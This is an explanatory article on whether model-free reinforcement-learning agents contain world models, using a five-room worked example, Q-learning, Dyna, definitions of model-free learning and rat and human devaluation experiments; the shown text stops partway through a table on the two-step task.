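# Do model-free reinforcement-learning agents have world models?

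## Learning with and without a model of the environment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot's controller, learns from rewards how to act. Researchers divide its methods into model-based and model-free. A model-based method predicts what each action will do to the environment and uses the predictions to choose the best one. A model-free method learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, without making such predictions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) follows the usual textbook account, in which a model-free agent learns the best action for each situation directly from interaction, an approach also called direct reinforcement learning.

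The labels "model-free" and "model-based" describe how people build and train an agent, but they do not determine what the agent contains after training. A neural network might learn to predict its environment even though nobody designed it to, and a component that its designers call a model might predict little about the world. Investigating either possibility requires terms that apply to both kinds of agent.

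### States, rewards and values

The standard mathematical description of an agent acting step by step is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r (a single number), and moves to a next state s′. The transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. These probabilities depend on nothing earlier than the current state. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as a requirement on the state rather than on the environment, so the state must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future.

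A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. A good policy collects a lot of reward over the long run, with later rewards weighted less according to a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The next reward counts in full, the one after it is multiplied by γ, the one after that by γ², and so on. The value of a state is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from there if it follows a given policy. A Q-value is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. A state that gives no reward may still have a high value if it regularly leads to states that give a lot.

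Q-values at one step constrain Q-values at the next. For the best possible policy, the constraint is the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

The sum runs over every possible next state s′, and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. The term in brackets is the reward for moving to s′ plus the discounted Q-value of the best action there. The transition function weights this term by the probability of reaching s′. (For a policy that is not the best one, an average over the policy's own choices replaces the maximum.) If the environment has finitely many states and the discount factor is below 1, exactly one set of Q-values satisfies the equation for every state and action.

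### Planning in five rooms

An agent moves through a building with five rooms. From room 1 it can go Left, into room 2, or Right, into room 3. The only door onward from room 2 leads to room 4, and the only door onward from room 3 leads to room 5. The agent receives a reward of 10 for entering room 4, 1 for entering room 5, and 0 for any other move. The episode ends in room 4 or 5, and the discount factor is 0.9.

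The Q-values are easiest to find from the far end. Going on from room 2 is worth 10, and going on from room 3 is worth 1. Going Left from room 1 earns nothing by itself but puts the agent one step from the 10, so

Q(1, Left) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9

and, by the same reasoning,

Q(1, Right) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

The best policy goes Left.

Each of these lines is one step of planning with a known transition function. The planner picks a state and an action, looks up where the action leads, adds the reward to the discounted best Q-value in the next state, and stores the result. Every door leads to only one place, so the sum in the Bellman equation has a single term. If Left led to room 2 only 80% of the time and to room 3 otherwise, the planner would weight the two outcomes by their probabilities and get 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 7.38.

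An agent with a model can work out what an action would do in a state without being in that state. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2018) defines a model as "reversible access" to the dynamics of the environment, which means the agent can query any state and action, in any order, and return to the same state as often as it likes. Without a model, the agent has to continue from wherever its last action took it.

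### Q-learning

The best-known model-free method is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, present it as a way for agents to learn to act optimally "without requiring them to build maps". After every real move the agent adjusts one number:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received and s′ is the state it has reached. The sum r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is a new estimate of the move's value. Subtracting the old Q(s, a) from it gives the error in the old estimate, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that error the agent corrects. The rule does not use the transition function. The planner sums over all possible next states, while the Q-learner uses only the one it reached. Over many visits, each outcome influences the estimate according to how often it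 occurs, so the agent does not need to know the probabilities.

Suppose the learning rate is 0.5, all Q-values start at zero, and the agent walks from room 1 through room 2 to room 4 several times. On the first walk, Q(1, Left) stays at zero because the Q-values in room 2 are still zero. The Q-value of the move from room 2 to room 4 then rises to 5. On the second walk, Q(1, Left) rises to 0.5 × (0.9 × 5) = 2.25, and on the third to 4.5. With more walks, it approaches 9. The reward's effect on Q-values spreads backwards one room at a time, and only through doors that the agent uses.

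Watkins and Dayan proved that the Q-values converge to the optimal ones with probability 1 if the rewards are bounded, the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and the learning rates shrink at a suitable pace. The proof also assumes a look-up table with a separate entry for each state and action. Watkins had already shown that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly when the values are stored in other ways, so the guarantee does not extend to the neural networks that later agents use.

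Such an agent can choose well without knowing where the doors lead because, as Sutton and Barto explain, Q-values store the results of looking one step ahead. If the agent knew only that room 2 has value 10 and room 3 has value 1, it would still need the transition function to tell which door leads to which room. With Q-values, it only needs to compare the values of the two doors, 9 and 0.9.

Dyna, a design that Richard Sutton introduced in the early 1990s, combines the two approaches. After each real move, a Dyna agent makes the ordinary Q-learning update and records what happened, gradually building a model. It then picks some previously tried states and actions at random, looks up their results in the model, and applies the same update to these simulated moves. Sutton and Barto compared agents in a maze of 47 states that differed only in the number of simulated moves per real move. The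 agent with no simulated moves needed about 25 episodes to reach near-optimal performance, the agent with five needed about five episodes, and the agent with fifty needed only three.

A learned model can also be wrong. In another of their mazes, a shortcut opened after 3,000 steps, and the standard Dyna agent never switched to it. Its model contained no shortcut, so more planning made it less likely to find one. A variant with a bonus for trying actions it had not taken for a long time found the new route.

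### Two ways to change the building

After enough training, the planner and the Q-learner have the same Q-values for the five rooms and make the same choices, so an observer cannot tell them apart by watching them walk. A revaluation test can distinguish them. The experimenter changes something away from the starting point, lets the agent discover the change there, and then checks whether its choice at the start adjusts without further trial and error.

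In a reward revaluation, only the rewards change, so the doors still lead to the same rooms. Suppose room 5 now gives a reward of 20, and the agent learns this by starting in room 3 several times. The planner updates its record of room 5's reward and recalculates Q(1, Right) = 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18, so it goes Right the next time it is in room 1. The Q-learner's Q-value for going on from room 3 rises to 20, but its rule changes only the entry for the move it has just made. Its Q(1, Right) is therefore still 0.9, and it still goes Left.

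To correct that entry, the Q-learner must go Right from room 1 again, which it now does only in an occasional random exploratory move. A single update at a learning rate of 0.5 then raises the entry to 0.9 + 0.5 × (18 − 0.9) = 9.45, just above the value for Left.

Sutton and Barto make the same point with a hypothetical rat that has learned a maze with two successive turns and four goal boxes. Someone puts the rat directly into the box that had the largest reward, and it finds that the reward has dropped from 4 to 1. A rat with a model can change its first turn on the next run to reach the box with a reward of 3, but a rat with stored action values has to walk the old route, perhaps many times, before its choices change.

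A transition revaluation changes where the doors lead but not the rewards. In this example, the rewards are back to their original values of 10 and 1, but rooms 2 and 3 swap destinations, so that room 2 leads to room 5 and room 3 to room 4. The agent learns about the swap by starting in rooms 2 and 3. The planner now calculates 0.9 for Left and 9 for Right, so it switches to Right. The Q-learner keeps its old values, goes Left, and collects 1.

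| Agent and situation | Q(1, Left) | Q(1, Right) | Choice in room 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents, before any change | 9 | 0.9 | Left |
| Planner, room 5 pays 20 | 9 | 18 | Right |
| Q-learner, room 5 pays 20 | 9 | 0.9 | Left |
| Planner, rooms 2 and 3 swap destinations | 0.9 | 9 | Right |
| Q-learner, rooms 2 and 3 swap destinations | 9 | 0.9 | Left |

A Dyna agent would pass both tests if it had time to simulate enough moves before returning to room 1. But when it chooses a move, it only reads its Q-values, as the Q-learner does. An agent can therefore pass a revaluation test without ever looking ahead while deciding.

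Psychologists use the same design with people. In the task that *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes, participants first saw two sequences of three stimuli, each followed by a different reward. They then saw shortened sequences that began with the second stimulus, with either the rewards or the third stimuli swapped. Finally, they chose between the two starting stimuli, which they had not seen since the first phase. Researchers have traditionally taken success in both conditions as a sign of model-based learning. Distinguishing the two conditions is still useful, because some methods fall between model-free and model-based learning. One is the successor representation, a learned table of how often, with discounting, the agent will visit each state from a given start under its current policy. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free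 mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) uses it to build model-based computation on top of model-free learning.

### What a trained agent may contain

The Q-learner in the five rooms holds four numbers that are easy to interpret. An agent built from a deep neural network holds millions of weights, and none of them carries a label such as "Q-value of going Left from room 1". Training adjusts the weights to earn more reward or predict it better. A model-free training rule allows the network to learn to predict the consequences of actions if that helps. Sutton and Barto's definition of a policy also allows this, since it covers everything from a simple table to an extensive search. A model-free agent may therefore contain more than the term "model-free" implies. The learned model in a model-based agent, meanwhile, may leave out parts of the environment. In MuZero, a game-playing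 program from Google DeepMind, the model has to predict rewards, values and moves, but not what the board will look like.

Some researchers have long thought that a trained model-free agent does not need a model of its environment. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can arise without explicit representations of it. By contrast, *General agents contain world models* (2025) concludes that the policy of a sufficiently general agent encodes all the information needed to simulate its environment.

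Part of the disagreement is about what "world model" means. For this question, a world model is something that predicts what follows from each action. An encoding of the environment's current state is only a state representation. Even under this definition, "the agent has a world model" can be any of at least three claims of different strength.

The weakest claim is that the agent has a recoverable model, meaning that an outsider can compute a transition function from its choices or values, whether or not the agent uses that function. The Q-learner's four Q-values meet this standard. If an outsider knows the rewards and knows that each door always leads to the same place, then Q(1, Left) = 9 must equal the reward for entering some room plus 0.9 times the best Q-value in that room. This sum is 9 for room 2, but 8.1, 0.9, 10 and 1 for rooms 1, 3, 4 and 5, so Left must lead to room 2. The same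 reasoning shows where the other three doors lead. The agent still fails both revaluation tests.

Recovery does not always work. If rooms 4 and 5 both gave a reward of 10, Left and Right would both be worth 9, and the outsider could not tell rooms 2 and 3 apart. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem. In a maze with one goal, a Q-value shows whether an action brings the agent closer to the goal, but not which of several equally distant places the action leads to. The paper proves that training on a sufficiently rich set of goals removes this ambiguity.

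Saying that an agent represents a model is a stronger claim. It requires the agent's internal states or weights to contain information about the dynamics in a form that its later processing uses. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) argues that testing for this means examining the network and not only its performance. The paper points out that a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a look-up table of move sequences, and that crediting it with a model of the game would be unhelpful. However, the paper's criteria cover only the representation of the current state and leave the effects of actions to later work, so a network could satisfy them without having a world model in the sense used here.

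The strongest claim is that the agent uses a model to plan, meaning that it predicts the consequences of possible actions and chooses what to do based on those predictions. The planner in the five rooms is built to do this, but researchers have to show that a trained network does.

A recent experiment shows how easily these claims are confused. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, studied an agent that had learned to play Crafter, a survival game, through Proximal Policy Optimization, a widely used model-free method. They changed one feature of a game state at a time and observed how the agent's value estimate responded. After long training, the estimate distinguished a diamond that was present from one that the agent could collect, which typically requires tools such as a pickaxe. Naderi and colleagues conclude that the value function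 forms a world model. Their result is good evidence that the estimate reflects what makes a reward attainable. But with enough experience of diamonds with and without pickaxes, a plain Q-learner's table would also reflect this, without predicting any next state.

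## What makes an algorithm model-free

What the name "model-free" rules out depends on how researchers define it. Three definitions are in use, and they disagree about several well-known algorithms.

### Design, memory and access

An algorithm is usually called model-free if its design has no explicit transition function. This definition includes Q-learning and excludes the planner in the five rooms. It is easy to apply when a program has a component called "model", but harder when some other component plays the same role.

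Strehl and Li (2006), in *PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say that a hard and fast rule is difficult to state, and they adopt a "crisp, if somewhat unintuitive" definition based on memory. An environment with S states and A actions has S²A transition probabilities, one for each combination of state, action and next state. By this definition, an algorithm is model-free if its memory use always grows more slowly than S²A as the environment gets larger. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, a full transition table has 10 million entries, while a table of Q-values has 10,000.

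Their algorithm, Delayed Q-learning, is model-free under this definition. It starts every Q-value at the highest possible level and always takes the action with the highest Q-value. It changes a Q-value only after trying that action in that state a set number of times, and only if the average result is clearly lower than the stored value. They proved that the number of steps on which the agent acts noticeably worse than the best policy grows roughly in proportion to S × A. The best earlier guarantees, all for model-based algorithms, grew with S²A, roughly the number of transition probabilities to estimate. An agent can therefore learn to act well with too little experience to estimate the full transition function, so good behaviour alone does not show that it has learned that function.

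The memory definition has odd results, however. If taking a given action in a given state always leads to the same next state, a complete model only has to store that next state for each state and action. This takes about as much memory as the Q-values, so an algorithm that stores a perfect model of the five rooms can count as model-free. In a video game, the number of possible screens is so large that no neural network uses anywhere near S²A memory, so every agent counts as model-free, including those built around a learned model.

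Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes*, object that counting memory offers little insight once an agent uses anything other than tables. They instead define model-free algorithms by the information they can access about a state. The definition starts with a set of candidate functions, such as all the Q-functions that the learner considers possible. These functions give a list of numbers for each state, with one number for each function and action. An algorithm is model-free if this list is all the information it gets about a state, so it cannot distinguish two states with identical lists, however different they are otherwise.

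### The cost of seeing only values

Sun and colleagues use this definition to prove that model-free algorithms can need exponentially more experience than model-based ones. Their proof uses an environment that works like a combination lock. The agent enters a code of pluses and minuses one symbol at a time, and the state records the symbols entered so far. At the end, the lock replaces every wrong symbol with a 2. The agent gets a reward of 1 if no 2 appears and 0 otherwise.

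Suppose the code is + − − + and the agent enters + + − −. The final state is + 2 − 2. A learner that sees this state and knows that each symbol changes independently of the others can tell that the second and fourth symbols were wrong, so it opens the lock on the next attempt.

A learner that is model-free by access has 16 candidate Q-functions, one for each possible code. All 16 assign the value 0 to any final state that contains a 2, so the learner sees the same list of 16 zeros after every failed attempt. The lists for earlier states do not help either, because they only show which candidate codes match the symbols entered so far. Each failure therefore rules out only one code, and there are more than a million codes when the code has 20 symbols.

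To prove this, Sun and colleagues compare the lock with a second one that turns every symbol into a 2 after any mistake. No learner can open the second lock efficiently, because a failed attempt gives no information about which symbols were wrong. The lists of values are the same for both locks, so a model-free learner must behave identically with both. If it makes far fewer attempts than there are codes, then for at least one code it has at least a one-in-three chance of ending with a policy that falls short of the best one by more than half the available reward.

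The result depends heavily on the choice of candidate functions. Sun and colleagues show that the gap disappears if the learner also considers Q-functions for other rewards that each depend on a single symbol. The lists then reveal the whole state, and the learner needs only a constant number of attempts. The model-based learner also starts with more prior knowledge, since its set of candidate models must include the true environment, while the model-free learner's set only has to include the right Q-function.

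In small tabular environments, the access definition counts every algorithm as model-free. If the candidates include every possible Q-function, one of them is 1 in room 3 and 0 elsewhere, another is 1 in room 4 and 0 elsewhere, and so on. The list of their values in the current room therefore identifies the room. An algorithm could use this list to build a transition table and plan, so even the planner in the five rooms counts as model-free.

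### Replay buffers

Many model-free agents use experience replay, in which the agent stores transitions (a state, an action, a reward and the next state) in a buffer and reuses them for later updates. DQN, the Q-learning agent that DeepMind trained on Atari video games, learns entirely from samples drawn from this buffer. Vanseijen and Sutton (2015), in *A Deeper Look at Planning as Learning from Replay*, point out that replay can be seen either as a way to avoid a model or as model-based learning in which the stored experience is the model. They prove that a model-based method and a model-free method with replay can produce exactly the same sequence of value functions when estimating the values of a fixed policy.

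Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, explain why replaying stored transitions can be equivalent to learning from a model. If an agent's learned model perfectly matches every transition so far, and the agent uses it only to simulate transitions from states it has visited, then the simulated transitions are the same as the stored ones and produce the same updates. In their general scheme for model-based learning, the main difference between DQN and Dyna is that DQN looks up a stored transition where Dyna would query a model.

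A replay buffer would also let the Q-learner in the five rooms adjust when the reward in room 5 changes to 20. It can replay an old move from room 1 to room 3 and update the value of that move using the new value of room 3. Once the buffer no longer contains the old reward for room 5, enough replay brings Q(1, Right) to 18 without another visit to room 1. The same process works when the destinations are swapped. An agent that almost everyone calls model-free can therefore pass both revaluation tests if it has time to replay before it chooses.

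Replay can also match a learned model in practice. In 2019, van Hasselt and colleagues compared Rainbow, a version of DQN, with SimPLe, an agent that learned a model of each game and trained its policy only on simulated play. Both had about 100,000 interactions with each of 26 Atari games. Rainbow used 3.2 million replayed transitions and SimPLe used 15.2 million simulated ones, yet Rainbow's median score was about 25% higher, and it did better in 17 of the games. This is evidence that simulated experience is not inherently better than stored experience, though the comparison covers only models that generate extra training data.

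A replay buffer has no entry for an action the agent never tried, and in a complex environment it rarely contains the agent's exact current state. A learned model can generalise to such cases, so the agent can use it to search forward from its current state. Van Hasselt and colleagues let a Q-learning agent in a small maze search ahead with a learned model before each move, and deeper searches reduced the number of steps it needed.

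Generalising also has risks. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that one standard method of learning values is stable when it replays complete episodes uniformly, but can diverge when a learned model supplies the next states. The model may predict states whose values the agent never updates directly, and errors in those values can then grow.

Dyna raises a different problem for the definitions, because it uses its explicit model only between moves. Alver and Precup (2022), in *A Look at Value-Based Decision-Time vs. Background Planning Methods Across Different Settings*, call this background planning, as opposed to decision-time planning. Deleting the model after training would not change the agent's choices, at least until the environment changed. Its Q-table could be identical to one learned without a model. For such an agent, "model-based" describes only how it learned its values.

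### When learning values amounts to solving a model

In one setting, model-free and model-based learning give the same answer, even though the model-free method stores no transitions. Temporal-difference learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning, adjusts each estimated value towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Its linear form estimates a state's value as a weighted sum of features, which are numbers that describe the state. *An Analysis of Linear Models, Linear Value-Function Approximation, and Feature Selection* (Parr, Li and colleagues, 2008) proves that, for a fixed policy, the values this method settles on are exactly those of a linear model built from the same features.

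Let Φ be a table with one row for each state and one column for each feature, and let w be the list of weights, so that the estimated values are Φw. Let R be the expected reward in each state and P the table of probabilities of moving from one state to another under the policy. The ideal values would equal R + γPΦw, but a weighted sum of the features usually cannot match this exactly. Temporal-difference learning settles on the weights that give the closest match in the least-squares sense:

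w = (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀ (R + γPΦw)

The expression (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀ is the standard formula for a least-squares fit. (This version counts all states equally, but the result also holds if frequently visited states count for more.)

The model-based approach fits two things to the same features. A list of weights b predicts the reward, and a k × k table F predicts the features of the next state:

b = (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ΦᵀR

F = (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ΦᵀPΦ

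In this model, the value of a state is the predicted reward plus the discounted value of the predicted features, so the weights must satisfy

w = b + γFw.

Multiplying out the brackets in the first equation gives this one, because the resulting two terms are b and γFw. Both methods therefore have the same solution, w = (I − γF)⁻¹b, where I is the identity matrix. The solution exists as long as no state has infinite value under the model.

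The equivalence holds even when the model is inaccurate. Suppose an agent in the five rooms always goes from room 1 through room 2 to room 4, and its only feature is each room's true value, which is 9 in room 1, 10 in room 2 and 0 in room 4, where the episode ends. The formulas give b = 100/181, F = 90/181 and w = 1, so the estimated values are perfect, but the model's predictions of rewards and next features are mostly wrong. In room 1 it predicts a reward of 4.97, when the real reward is 0, and a next feature of 4.48, when the real one is 10. The errors cancel, since 4.97 + 0.9 × 4.48 is 9. Parr and colleagues note that errors cancel in this way whenever the true value is the only feature.

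The agent also does not need to store this model. The agent's single weight, 1, fits every combination of b and F in which b = 1 − 0.9F, so the weight alone does not determine F. The model also describes only one policy, whereas a world model has to predict what follows from each action. Parr and colleagues extend the result to Q-values by using features of states and actions together, but the model still assumes that the agent follows its current policy after the first action. Van Hasselt and colleagues caution that such equivalences do not carry over straightforwardly to non-linear functions, such as deep networks, or to learning which actions to take.

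### Simple rules, complicated values

Despite these overlaps, the distinction is arguably more than bookkeeping, because a transition function and a Q-function for the same environment can differ greatly in complexity. In *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023) measure this complexity by the size of the logical circuit needed to compute each function.

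Their simplest example is a row of n bits, each 0 or 1. Each action flips the bits at two positions, and the agent receives a reward whenever all the bits are 0. The rule for how the state changes is simple, because each new bit depends only on its old value and on whether the action picked its position. But to know whether a state has any value, the agent must know whether the number of 1s is even. Flipping two bits never changes whether that number is even, so 1100 can reach 0000 but 1000 cannot.

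Deciding whether a count is even is called the parity problem. Computer scientists proved in the 1980s that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of layers cannot solve it unless the number of gates grows faster than any polynomial in n. The transition function and the reward need only a fixed number of layers and a modest number of gates. Zhu and colleagues prove the same kind of separation for a broader class of environments, in which a pointer moves along the bits and the agent decides whether to flip each one.

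The theorem does not show that neural networks have the same difficulty. An artificial neuron adds up its inputs, which makes counting easy, and a network with a single hidden layer of about n neurons can compute parity. For networks, the relevant evidence is an experiment by Zhu and colleagues, who trained small networks, with two hidden layers of 32 units, to predict the next state, the reward or the Q-value in five simulated robot tasks. In all five, the error was much larger for Q-values than for next states or rewards. The comparison somewhat favours next-state prediction, because the error is relative to the size of the state. If a robot moves only slightly between steps, a network can achieve a low error by copying the current state.

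A value function can also be simpler than a model of the environment. Much of an environment may have no effect on reward, such as a screen showing random noise, and learning to predict all of it wastes effort. Sun and colleagues give this as a reason model-free methods might sometimes learn more efficiently. Neither kind of function is simpler in general, but where the rules are simple and the values complicated, a network trained only on values might benefit from learning the rules and computing the values from them. Whether training produces such a network is an empirical question.

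### What each definition says about a trained agent

The three definitions classify the same algorithms as follows.

| Algorithm | By design | By memory | By access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with a table | model-free | model-free | model-free |
| DQN with a buffer of fixed size | model-free, unless the buffer counts as a model | model-free | model-free |
| Temporal-difference learning with linear features | model-free | model-free | model-free |
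| Dyna with a table that stores one next state per action | model-based | model-free | model-free |
| Planner with a full table of probabilities | model-based | model-based | model-free |
| Learner that models the lock symbol by symbol | model-based | model-free | model-based |

The design definition supports claims about how an agent learned and which components its designers gave it. It also supports the claim that an agent does not plan when it acts, if the deployed agent consists of a Q-table and a rule for picking the highest entry. The definition does not rule out planning in a deep network, whose layers may carry out computations that nobody designed.

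An agent whose memory is much smaller than S²A cannot store a separate probability for every possible transition in an arbitrary environment. It may still store a compact model, because most environments of interest are regular enough to allow one. For example, the lock's code is short even though the number of states grows exponentially with the code's length.

The access definition supports claims about what an agent could have learned. If every function available to the learner gives the same output for two states, the learner cannot model the difference between them. This limit is informative when the set of functions is small. A deep network that receives the full screen can compute a huge variety of functions, so the definition rules out very little.

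## Tests of model use in animals and people

Psychologists disagreed about whether animals use a model of their environment decades before reinforcement learning became a field of computer science. In the first half of the twentieth century, most favoured stimulus-response theories, in which reward strengthens the link between a situation and an action. Edward Tolman argued that rats instead learn a map of a maze and use it to find their way. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) describes the classic evidence for his view. Experimenters let rats explore a maze without any reward. When food was later placed there, these rats learned the way to it faster than rats that were new to the maze.

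Maze results have other possible explanations, however. Animals may have special abilities for finding their way around, or they may simply approach places that they associate with food. Later researchers therefore used levers instead. The two theories make opposite predictions about a rat that presses a lever for food (Drummond and Niv, 2024). If the rat has learned what pressing leads to, it should press less once it no longer wants the food, or once pressing no longer produces it. If past rewards have merely strengthened the habit of pressing, neither change should affect how much it presses at first.

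### Outcome devaluation

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them another type for free. They then gave one group an aversion to the food it had worked for, and a control group an aversion to the free food. (In such experiments, the rat eats the food and then receives an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it ill.) Both groups could then press the lever again, but it no longer delivered anything. The rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the control group.

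Both groups had acquired an aversion, and later tests confirmed that the aversions were about equally strong, so a general effect of illness cannot explain the difference. The rats also could not have discovered by trial and error that pressing now led to something unpleasant, because the lever gave no food during the test. The natural explanation is that they had learned that pressing produced this food, later learned that the food was bad, and combined the two.

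This is a reward revaluation, like the change to the reward in room 5. A Q-learner would fail the test by pressing as often as the control group.

The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed in 1990 that such experiments can show when an animal's behaviour justifies attributing beliefs and desires to it. The action must result from a belief that it causes some outcome and a desire for that outcome. *Actions and Habits* (2018), a chapter in a book edited by Morris, Bornstein and Shenhav, explains that researchers test the desire criterion by changing the value of the outcome. The belief criterion also requires this change to affect behaviour through the relation between the action and the outcome. A rat could fail this criterion and still press less, because the sight of the lever might remind it of a food it dislikes even if it doesn't know that pressing delivers the food.

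Experimenters can also change what the action does. In Dolan and Dayan's example, an animal learns to press a lever for a reward, and then starts to receive the reward equally often without pressing. A goal-directed animal presses less. This resembles a transition revaluation, but it is a weaker test if the animal keeps pressing during the change, because it can learn from the results of its own presses.

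In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) describe behaviour that fails their criteria. A pigeon had learned that a small visual signal predicted food, and it pecked at the signal. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever the bird pecked. The pecking died out because the signal no longer preceded food, but once the bird stopped, food followed the signal again and the pecking returned. The pigeon went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. If it had known that pecking prevented the food, it would have had no reason to resume once stopping had brought the food back.

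Heyes and Dickinson insist on unnatural test conditions because evolution fits an animal's behaviour to its normal surroundings. The behaviour therefore looks rational there whether or not the animal has beliefs about what its actions do. Training fits a neural network to its training environment in much the same way, so good performance there is weak evidence that the network predicts the results of its actions.

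"Goal-directed" also has a looser meaning that these tests do not address. *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* is an online essay that compares the psychologists' term with its use in AI safety. In the discussion under it, one commenter argues that powerful model-free agents usually seem goal-directed, including OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, and AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft II. Another example in the discussion is a program that solves mazes by always following the right-hand wall. It reaches the exit of any maze without detached walls, but it has no model of the maze and would fail the belief criterion.

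### Why a goal-directed animal might fail

An animal can know what its action produces and still fail a devaluation test if it has not learned the outcome's current value. Heyes and Dickinson mention rats that experimenters made thirsty instead of hungry. The rats changed how much they worked for sugar water only if they had previously consumed both sugar water and food pellets while thirsty.

Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, show that failing a test of model use can be misleading. They trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar water. They then made half the rats ill right after a session with sugar water, and the other half six hours later, when the illness no longer affected the value of the drink. In a test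 without sugar water, the rats made ill right after the session performed the final action less often than the others but the initial action just as often, so the initial action seemed to have become a habit.

In a further experiment, all the rats fell ill immediately, but half of them then tasted the sugar water again before the test. These rats did reduce the initial action. The taste gave them no new information about what the action led to, so they must already have learned that. Until then, they had lacked experience of how unpleasant the sugar water had become. Balleine and colleagues suggest that the final action changed sooner because cues close to the reward influence it directly, through a different process.

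The problem also affects research on people. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers mistake goal-directed actions for habits when a procedure does not devalue the outcome enough.

Even so, there is good evidence that animals form habits. Dolan and Dayan report that behaviour usually starts out goal-directed and becomes habitual after long training, especially when the animal has only one action and one type of reward. In the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, the dorsolateral region supports habits and the dorsomedial region supports goal-directed action. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral region remain sensitive to devaluation even after long training, while damage to the dorsomedial region makes habits appear early. Two areas of the frontal cortex show a similar contrast.

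The effect of long training is less certain in people. Dolan and Dayan describe an experiment by Tricomi and colleagues in which people with little training responded to devaluation and people with extensive training did not. However, *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts to produce habits through repetition, two of them with the task that Tricomi and colleagues used.

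### Habits as stored values

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, connected this research to reinforcement learning. They proposed that habits come from model-free control in the dorsolateral striatum and goal-directed actions from model-based control in the prefrontal cortex. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues describe this as the prevailing way to map animal behaviour onto reinforcement learning.

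In this account, the brain has both systems because each has a weakness. Planning takes more time and computation than looking up a stored value (Kool et al., 2018), but it makes better use of limited experience. Daw, Niv and Dayan suggest that the brain relies on whichever system's values are less uncertain. This would explain why habits take time to form. Stored values, like the Q-learner's in the five rooms, become accurate only with practice, and planning then improves little on them.

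However, devaluation experiments do not fully support this mapping. They show that the rats' behaviour depends on what their action produces, but not that the rats work out the consequences while standing in front of the lever. Like a Dyna agent, a rat could adjust its stored value for pressing between the illness and the test. A successor representation would also be enough to explain the behaviour.

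Some observations of rats in mazes bear more directly on decision-time planning. Rats sometimes pause where the paths split and look back and forth between them. Dolan and Dayan note that rats that do this more often learn better, and that rats do it less with practice. During these pauses, cells in the hippocampus that normally signal the rat's location also become active in a way consistent with exploring possible future paths.

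### The two-step task

In a standard devaluation experiment, the experimenter changes the value of an outcome only once. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) presents a task for people in which the values change continually, so every trial provides some evidence about how a person learns.

Each trial begins with a choice between two symbols, A and B. A leads to state X 70% of the time and state Y 30% of the time, and B has the opposite probabilities. In each state, the participant chooses between two more symbols, each of which pays out money with its own probability. The payout probabilities drift slowly between 25% and 75%, so participants have to keep learning, but the probabilities of reaching X and Y never change. The researchers told participants that A and B each led mainly to one state, but not which one.

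A model-based learner values an initial option by weighting the values of the two states:

Q(A) = 0.7 V(X) + 0.3 V(Y)

Q(B) = 0.3 V(X) + 0.7 V(Y)

Here V(X) and V(Y) are the values of the best options in each state. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

Q(A) − Q(B) = 0.4 [V(X) − V(Y)].

The learner therefore prefers whichever option usually leads to the state with the higher value. If it chooses A, lands in Y by an unlikely transition and gets a reward there, V(Y) rises. Since B leads to Y more often than A does, the learner becomes more likely to switch to B.

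A simple model-free learner raises or lowers the value of the option it chose according to whether a reward followed. After a reward, it becomes more likely to choose the same option again, whichever state it passed through.

For example, suppose each state offers only one symbol, all values start at 0.5, the learning rate is 0.5, and the learner has just chosen A. A reward of 1 raises the relevant value to 0.75, and no reward lowers it to 0.25.

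| Result of choosing A | Model-free Q(A), Q(B) | Model-free preference | Model-based Q(A), Q(B) | Model-based preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common transition to X, reward | 0.75, 0.5 | stay with A | 0.675, 0.575 | stay with A |
| Common transition to X, no reward | 0.25, 0.5 | switch to B | 0.325, 0.425 | switch to B |
| Rare transition to Y, reward | 0.75, 0.5 | stay with A | 0.575, 0.675 | switch to B |
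| Rare transition to Y, no reward | 0.25, 0.5 | switch to B | 0.425, 0.325 | stay with A |

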